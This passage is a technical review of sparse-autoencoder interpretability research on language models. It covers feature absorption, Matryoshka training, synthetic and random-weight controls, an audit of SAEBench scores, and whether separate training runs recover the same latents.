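- With absorption, the encoder row of the S latent becomes s − h, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The other latent's decoder column becomes s + h, and it fires alone at 1. The penalty is λ.

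With or without absorption, the autoencoder rebuilds the activation perfectly and treats other S words in the same way, so the smaller penalty with absorption gives a lower loss. Chanin and colleagues prove that, in this setting, each further step towards absorption lowers the loss. Their proof allows the column s + h to be longer than one. If training fixes every column at length one, the absorbing latent has to fire at 1.41 to compensate, but the resulting penalty of 1.41λ is still less than the 2λ without absorption.

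The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its absorption rate is the share of words, among those the probe classifies correctly, for which another latent activates in place of the general one. This rate probably underestimates absorption, because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent dominates the effect on the answer. In some of the team's small artificial examples, the general latent still activated, but only weakly.

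Absorption is a bigger problem than feature splitting, in which a concept divides cleanly among several latents. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, and a user who finds both can detect words starting with either. With absorption, a latent's label doesn't show which cases the latent misses. A latent labelled "harmful requests" could fail to activate on the kinds of harmful request that have their own latents.

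### How Matryoshka training helps, and what it gives up

If the latent for "short" comes late in a Matryoshka SAE's dictionary, the reconstructions that use only early latents will have an error unless the S latent fires on "short". Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained such SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAEs had 65,536 latents and five nested reconstructions, the smallest using the first 2,048 latents. The table compares one of these SAEs with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40.

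| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time, relative to BatchTopK | 1 | about 1.5 |

The extra training time would add about $12 to the $24 run in the cost example, a small price for a tenfold reduction in absorption. The two designs had comparable automated readability scores despite this large difference in absorption, so such scores cannot show that a latent covers its concept.

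*HiPACE* (2026) suggests that the lost explained variance may come from the specific latents. Once a general latent is in place, firing a specific one lowers the loss only if it removes more squared error than it adds in penalty, so fine detail can drop out. The argument assumes that the first latent matches the general concept, which the loss does not guarantee. Matryoshka SAEs also do not remove every kind of missed case. The absorption rates in the table come only from spelling, and Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs too.

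### What people can predict from a label

A user study in *Semantic Regexes* tested whether descriptions of latents help people predict when they will fire. For each of 12 GPT-2 latents, 24 AI experts read a description and tried to write three phrases that would activate the latent and a near-miss that would not. Some descriptions were in ordinary English and others in a compact notation for patterns such as any form of "expect" followed by "to". The compact descriptions worked as well as the English ones or better for 9 of the 12 latents.

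Extra words in a description could mislead participants. The English description of the "expected to" latent added that the phrase indicates anticipation, so one participant offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near-miss, but it activated the latent strongly. Descriptions could also be too short. Many participants who were told only that a latent concerned days of the week wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated it slightly. A longer description prompted fuller phrases, which activated it more strongly. The study used only latents with accurate descriptions and had no group without labels, so it shows that wording matters but not how much a typical label helps.

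It also did not test whether people could predict what the model would write. The human evaluations that Feldhus and Kopf survey mostly collect ratings of, for example, whether a description is correct, readable or plausible. Better labels may not be enough for people to make such predictions. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* writes better labels than a single request produces, but a more accurate account of when a latent fires can still leave out what the latent does.

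Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The label based on when the latent fires scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing would score 0.5. Across the latents they tested, those whose labels scored worse on fuzzing tended to have slightly more predictable effects on the output. A poor readability score is therefore not a good reason to discard a latent.

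A plausible label can also suggest the wrong effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose most strongly activating passages suggested that it represented an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. If the label were right, turning the latent up should have produced more of them. At a moderate strength, the model instead began to sound like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared. A search through 50 latents found no other coherent change of this kind, but steering strong enough to change the model's style usually also damaged its text, so the search could not show how common such cases are.

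A good label therefore means that when the latent is active at the strengths tested, the text probably fits the description. Showing that the latent fires whenever the text fits requires a sensitivity test, and showing that the model uses the concept requires an intervention. On the word "short", for example, the model used the first letter through a latent whose label mentions only the word, while the "starts with S" latent did not fire. Someone who read only the labels might conclude that the model was not representing the first letter.

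## Random controls and synthetic data with known answers

Nobody has a list of a real model's directions to check an SAE against, so some researchers build artificial activations from directions they chose and count how many the SAE finds. Others replace part of the SAE, or the language model's weights, with random numbers and see whether the usual scores fall. If the scores barely fall, a high score is poor evidence that training found anything.

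### Searching for 3,200 known directions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them, at strengths close to 1. They trained four SAE designs on this data, all with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. For each true direction, they found the decoder column with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

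When all 3,200 directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although each explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 directions had a similarity above 0.8 with any decoder column of the BatchTopK SAE. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it fixes the number of active latents on every sample, so training has fewer alternative solutions.

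Real concepts differ greatly in frequency, so in a second test the chance that a direction was active ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. The frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale that covers 4.3 powers of ten, so the most frequent fraction q of the directions supplies this share of all activity:

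share ≈ 1 − 10^(−4.3q)

An SAE that has found only the most common 8% of directions (q = 0.08) can account for 55% of what it has to reconstruct, and most of the directions it has missed hardly affect its loss. Explained variance did not distinguish between the designs, even though TopK had found about five times as many directions as the others.

The data also packed 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions, with 20 active at once. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1, and the overlaps with the 20 active directions add up. By a rough calculation, about 50 of the 3,180 inactive directions have a larger dot product with the input than a typical active one, so even an encoder with the true directions as its rows would often pick the wrong latents. But TopK found almost every direction when all were active equally often, so crowding alone does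 not explain why the other designs failed.

### A larger synthetic test

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a less crowded test with more structure. It has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most of the directions are arranged in trees. For example, a "golden retriever" direction could be active only when "dog" is, and never together with another breed. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of directions.

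The main score treats each latent as a detector of the true direction closest to it. It combines precision P and recall R into one number, F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974. The comparison is not exact, because the SAE score is averaged over latents and the probe score over the 4,096 most frequent directions. Every concept in this data is a direction by construction, so nonlinear concepts cannot explain the SAEs' lower score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs' designs and training are responsible.

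One objection is that having only one latent for every four directions encourages an SAE to blend several directions into one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that real SAEs also have too few latents and that a good design should work despite this. They also concede that nobody knows how many directions a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the size of the gap may be different in language models.

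An SAE can also reconstruct its inputs well without recovering the true directions. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, a Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance of the five designs but recovered the directions poorly. As the researchers made the space more crowded, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell, which suggests that it was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce its error.

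The synthetic tests do not agree on which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark with an L0 of 20, TopK came closest to the true directions, with an average similarity of 0.64, and Matryoshka came last, with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK and measured recovery differently, so the two rankings do not strictly conflict, but neither is a safe basis for choosing an SAE for a real model.

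### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one part held at or near random values:

- In a Frozen Decoder SAE, the decoder columns are random and never change. Training fits only the encoder.
- In a Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE, the columns start out random and can move, but after each step the training code pulls back any column whose similarity with its starting point has dropped below 0.8.
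- In a Frozen Encoder SAE, the encoder rows are random and never change. Training fits the decoder and the thresholds above which latents fire.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing. The editing score measures how well an edit changes one fact about something, such as a city, without changing other facts about it.

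| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on readability, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

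The paper's headline result is that the controls match trained SAEs on readability (0.87 for the controls against 0.90 for the trained SAEs), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single control matched the trained SAE on all three measures. The probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder, which was poor at editing, and the editing figure comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which was worse at probing.

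Each editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one Frozen Decoder SAE had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527. The gap is small mostly because the trained SAE's edits achieved little. The Frozen Decoder's 0.554 in the table is also close to the score for an edit with no effect.

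### How random the controls are

The Soft-Frozen Decoder has more freedom than a similarity of 0.8 suggests. Let r be a column's random starting point and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The constraint allows the column

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

because w has length one (0.64 + 0.36 = 1) and a similarity of 0.8 with r. Its similarity with u is 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given concept would reach only about 0.09. Training can therefore turn a soft-frozen column much further towards a concept than chance would put it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given concept lying within the range of any column is below 10^−315. This rules out a column that matches the concept exactly, but not one that points partly towards it.

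The permitted movement turns out to matter a lot. With starting points drawn evenly from all directions, explained variance was 0.430 for frozen columns, 0.785 for soft-frozen ones and 0.852 for free ones, so movement within the limit closed 84% of the gap. (The Frozen Decoder in the table did better than 0.430 because its random columns favour the directions in which real activations vary most.)

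Korznikov and colleagues' stricter versions support their argument better. When each column must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting point, it can reach a similarity of only 0.31 with a direction at right angles to that point. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the editing score was still 0.681 and the one-latent probing score was 0.637. An SAE can evidently do most of what the editing test requires with mostly random columns.

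The encoder can also still learn when the decoder is frozen. Readability and probing scores depend only on when and how strongly latents fire, which the encoder determines. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder of a trained Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. For comparison, Chanin scored an SAE with the same L0 and entirely random weights.

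| | Trained | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Probing, 3 datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling ruined the editing score and left the other three unchanged, so a dictionary could have excellent readability and probing scores and still be useless for steering. The fully random SAE did clearly worse than the trained one on every row. Chanin presents the audit as a complement to the frozen controls, but this result contradicts the strongest reading of those controls, that the standard scores cannot detect training at all. The margin was not wide, though. On the three probing datasets, the random SAE kept about two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands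 of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

Their own significance tests also favour trained SAEs. In 30 comparisons with frozen variants, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on one-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With three seeds each, the remaining cases are only weak evidence that the trained and frozen SAEs were equal.

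If a frozen control, an SAE with mostly random directions, does nearly as well as a trained SAE on a test, passing that test doesn't show that the trained SAE has found the model's concepts. The trained SAE may still have found them, but the test is too easy to establish it. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and they recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train all three controls. In the earlier cost example, this would add about $72 to a $24 run, a small expense for checking whether a score is meaningful.

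### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on randomised Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. In a third they used the models as they were before training. They also included a control that should fail, in which they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if the token had appeared before.

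In the largest model, readability scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the random and trained versions was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues (2023) that readability distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random network can produce readable latents because it preserves structure already in the text. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions are now the columns of WD, but the same few entries of z are nonzero, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks make activations sparser, but they leave open which effect matters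 more.

Latents from the random models tended to fire on one token or a handful at every depth, whereas those from the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The readability score does not measure this difference. A latent that fires only on the word "the" is easy to label and gets a high score, but it reveals nothing that the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs capture nothing more from trained models than from random ones. They first circulated their paper as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and later chose a title that faults the metrics. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the automatic labelling procedure partly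 explained them. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that chess differs from language, where important concepts tend to be rare and SAEs pick out whatever is rarely active.

The random-weight result weakens the argument that readable latents must be concepts the model learned. It weakens the evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet much less, because latents tied to single tokens could not fire on the same concept in several languages and in images.

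### Testing the benchmark

Most comparisons of SAE designs use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six of its scores. Chanin checked whether each score stays the same when repeated on the same SAE with a new random seed, whether it tracks the ground truth on synthetic data, and whether it improves as an SAE trains and distinguishes between different SAEs.

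For the first question, Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times. If s is the standard deviation of the five results, two SAEs scored once each differ reliably, at the 95% level, only if the gap exceeds

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Score | Average | s | Smallest reliable gap |
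|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Readability, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

These thresholds cover only the noise in scoring, and retraining the SAE adds more. In the comparison with frozen controls, the headline probing gap of 0.03 is below the threshold for a single pair of scores. The readability gap is also below its threshold. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents per SAE, and with that many, Chanin's repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.010, which puts the threshold at about 0.04. A modest advantage for trained SAEs could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

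The two scores that failed the audit both test whether removing latents removes a concept. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a profession classifier whose training examples are all male doctors and female nurses. The tester removes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. The tester removes the N latents that contribute most to one classifier, then subtracts the average damage to the other classifiers from the damage to that one.

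Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and added a perfect one built from the true directions. At the standard setting of 10 latents, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, SCR had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how closely the SAEs matched the true directions, so better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP had a correlation of about zero at its standard setting. Its correlation was higher, at 0.42, on directions the SAEs had no room to learn, where a good metric should detect nothing.

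Both scores also fell as real SAEs trained. TPP declined in all four SAEs of the main comparison when the tester removed 50 or more latents, and SCR declined in both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting. Choosing SAEs by these scores would therefore favour stopping training early. Chanin advises against using either score.

Of the scores tested, probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable. The usual version has five datasets, so a quirk in one can shift the average. The larger version also tries several strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a classifier from fitting noise) on held-back data and keeps the best, instead of using one fixed setting. It separated the four SAEs in the main comparison during training better than any other score apart from measures of reconstruction. Chanin could not run these datasets on synthetic activations, but similar probing tasks there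 did track the true directions, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts the SAEs could capture.

Even this score did not reliably distinguish SAEs that were nearly alike. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and the choice of variant accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the score. For 9 of the 34 scores in that experiment, a different variant ranked first in each of the three training runs.

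### Which earlier comparisons this weakens

Rankings of SAE designs based on SCR or TPP are now much weaker evidence, as are small differences between similar designs when the researchers trained and scored each SAE only once. Ghosh and colleagues' finding that SAEs need little training data is also less certain. Their one-latent probing score was 0.033 higher with the most data than with the least. That gap is just below the threshold for the five-dataset test, so more data could have a real benefit that is too small for such a test to confirm.

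Results with large effects are safer. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, but the drop in absorption with Matryoshka training is far bigger than any noise threshold in the table. Smith and colleagues' comparison of harmful-request detectors measured success at a stated task with known answers, so its result holds whether or not the SAE's directions are real concepts.

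## Whether repeated and larger training runs find the same directions

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a new seed leads to a different dictionary, a label such as "sarcasm" describes the language model together with one particular SAE, and claiming that the model itself has the concept requires further evidence. Instability also costs money because, as Song, Muhamed and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025), researchers can reuse their labels on a new SAE only if the same latents turn up again.

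### Pairing the latents of two runs

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 10 in one run has no particular relation to latent 10 in another. To compare runs, researchers compute the cosine similarity of every decoder column in one with every column in the other. In this invented example, each run has three latents:

| | Run 2, latent 1 | Run 2, latent 2 | Run 2, latent 3 |
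|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, latent P | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Run 1, latent Q | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Run 1, latent R | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Latent 1 is the nearest column to both P and Q, but a one-to-one matching uses each latent only once. It chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Here the pairs are P–1, Q–2 and R–3. Most researchers count a pair as the same direction if its similarity is at least 0.7, so P and Q have counterparts but R does not.

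This threshold allows two columns to be up to 46 degrees apart, but random directions in a large space are almost never that close. Matched latents also have similar activations. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched latents, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates.

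The choice of summary statistic changes how good the agreement looks. In the example, two-thirds of the latents have counterparts and the average similarity is 0.68. Song and colleagues report an average of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations and conclude that high consistency is attainable, but this doesn't mean that 80% of latents have a counterpart. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average, the share of decoder columns with similarity above 0.7, and a stricter share that also requires the encoder rows to match.

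### How much the runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the strict share in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. They also trained nine SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

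Many of the unmatched latents were readable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The latent paired with it in the other run fired on fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. So a single dictionary can lack a readable latent that another run finds, and failing to find a latent for a concept is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

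In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The table compares several designs. "Stable" latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

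| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct the activations least well. More training helps only up to a point, since about 8% of the latents in the TopK SAE were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

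Removing unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their firing less often. The labels of unstable latents mostly described spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word, while those of stable latents more often described phrases or meanings. Instability is therefore less of a concern for someone who wants an overall picture of a layer than for an investigator looking for a rare concept, because rare latents are the most likely to change with the seed.

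Some of the instability may arise because runs divide the same region of activation space differently. Two runs can describe the same plane equally well with different pairs of directions. In GPT-2, the main directions among one run's unstable columns also accounted well for the unstable columns of other runs. But the region they span has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so the overlap is weaker evidence than agreement within a few dimensions would be.

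Stability passes the random-weights control that readability failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many still had high readability scores. But agreement between runs is informative only if the runs start from different weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope used the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly come from starting with the same weights. Shi and colleagues raise the same problem with archetypal SAEs, which have a reputation for stability but begin every run from identical dictionaries.

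### Scores level off before latents settle

As the cost section reported, Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on at most a tenth of the usual data scored about as well on most tests. They then matched these SAEs' latents with those of the 500-million-token references. "Same partner" means that matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder columns gave the same reference latent. "Strict match" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7. Both SAEs are for Gemma-2-2B.

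| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

With 5 million tokens, almost none of the BatchTopK SAE's latents strictly matched, although the SAE scored well. Having the same partner does not ensure the same meaning. In one weakly aligned ReLU pair, the small-data latent fired on the word "average", while its reference partner fired on mathematical formatting.

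The comparison does not show how much of the mismatch more data would remove, because two full-length runs with different seeds would not match completely either. The SAEs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs, both latents had the same position in their dictionaries, which would be unlikely if the starting weights were different. If the weights were the same, agreement with a fresh seed could be lower. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility separately whenever researchers draw conclusions from individual latents.

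### Larger dictionaries and canonical units

A larger SAE can also split one latent into several, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three latents in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. If splitting continues however large the SAE, no dictionary size gives the definitive list of concepts.

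In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members do not break down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by "stitching" SAEs of different sizes, adding the contribution of a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller SAE's reconstruction and measuring the error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If it rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already represents, and should replace the most similar latents there.

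On GPT-2, latents from the larger SAE usually reduced the error if their columns had a similarity below 0.7 with every column of the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of these fired on "make sure", and on inputs where it fired, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and its latents were not just broader versions of those in the larger one.

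Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate why this happens with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape if two fire at a time, but only one has to fire if there are nine latents, one for each combination. A larger dictionary has room for the combinations, and the sparsity penalty favours them because fewer latents fire, which is also why it favours absorption.

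To look for such combinations, the team trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each column. The column for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

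The parts explained only 55% of the columns' variance, so the Einstein direction is not simply their sum. The quiz shows the labels are related, which could be true even if the model never builds one direction from the others. Stitching gives better evidence because it measures information the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that variation between SAEs is compatible with a fixed set of true concepts. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each activation is an exact sum of at most K directions, called atoms, drawn from a list of M, and different combinations of atoms never give the same activation. If the data contain a rich enough variety of combinations, the list is essentially unique. Any shorter list that described every activation exactly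 would need at least 2K directions for some activations.

A real SAE has fewer latents than there are atoms, and its reconstruction is inexact. The recovery principle covers this case. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. The total frequency of the atoms beyond the first m is

T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M

An SAE with m latents and a low enough error recovers every atom for which

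p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. A larger dictionary makes T(m) smaller, so it keeps the common atoms and adds rarer ones.

Peng and colleagues give an example of why training favours atoms. A small dictionary could use one entry for "tree by a sidewalk". Describing a tree on its own would then take that entry and a second one to cancel the sidewalk. Separate entries for "tree" and "sidewalk" cover all the cases without using more entries.

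The principle requires that any two atoms sometimes occur separately and that the SAE use the right number of active latents. Its guarantee is also weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the SAE's width, so an SAE 32 times as wide is guaranteed to recover less than six times as many.

Three predictions follow:

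- Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the atoms that are common in both.
- A large enough SAE should have latents for both a general concept and its special cases, so a general latent lost to splitting should eventually return.

The researchers tested these predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger SAEs.

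To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of data, and pairs of SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Directions from principal component analysis, which finds the axes of greatest variation, matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%. So similar data do not make every method produce similar directions. But principal components are a weak baseline because they must lie at right angles to one another.

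The third test used known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents detected the categories best at every level. The table shows what share of words with each two-letter prefix activated the Gemini latent that best detected words starting with "a".

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
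| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At width 2,048, other latents mixed the general "a" direction with "ab", "ap" or "as" and fired in place of the general latent, much as in feature absorption. At the largest width, the general latent reappeared, along with separate latents for the special cases. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, so too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting.

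### Why the findings seem to conflict

The choice of matching rule explains little of the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same set of matched latents whether they used nearest neighbours or one-to-one pairs, and Paulo and Belrose also found little difference. When Peng and colleagues discarded every pair with a competing match, the percentage of directions shared across datasets fell only from 26–59% to 25–57%.

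The difference between shares and counts matters more. Peng and colleagues also retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with new seeds:

| Width | Matched in the run with a new seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

The share that survives a new seed falls with width, as Paulo and Belrose found, but the number of such latents keeps growing, as the recovery principle predicts. Going from 4,096 to 32,768 latents added about 14,300 reproducible directions and 14,400 others. (The last column flatters the wider SAEs, which have fewer larger SAEs to match.)

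How often a latent fires partly explains whether it recurs in other SAEs. In the wider Gemini SAEs, a latent that persisted at every larger width fired more often than one that did not in about 80% of comparisons. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents tended to be unshared, although some unshared latents fired often. Frequency was a poor guide on Pythia-70m, where Lim and colleagues found that a stable latent fired more often than an unstable one only 61% of the time.

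The type of model may matter too. Peng and colleagues have not tested the theory on language model activations, which most SAE work studies. Results on language models range from 30% of latents shared on Llama 3 8B to an average reappearance rate of 75% on GPT-2, but those experiments also differ in width, layer and training length, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the model.

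Sparsity could explain the combined latents that Leask and colleagues found. Their SAEs grew from 768 to 98,304 latents, while the average number active per input (L0) stayed between 35 and 44. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts combined directions when that number is too low, and they raised it from 32 to 128 as their SAEs grew. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment on a wide dictionary with a higher L0 would test this explanation.

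But a higher L0, the number of latents active at a time, often makes latents less reproducible. On Pythia-70m, 64% of latents recurred across three seeds at an L0 of 64, but only 3% did at 256, which is half the number of dimensions in the activation. Even in Peng and colleagues' own tests, raising L0 from 32 to 128 in the Gemini SAE of width 4,096 cut the share of latents that persisted from 73% to 59%. Since nobody knows the right L0 in advance, a defender of the theory can blame almost any failure on the wrong choice. The theory would be easier to test if there were a way to choose L0 before checking which latents match.

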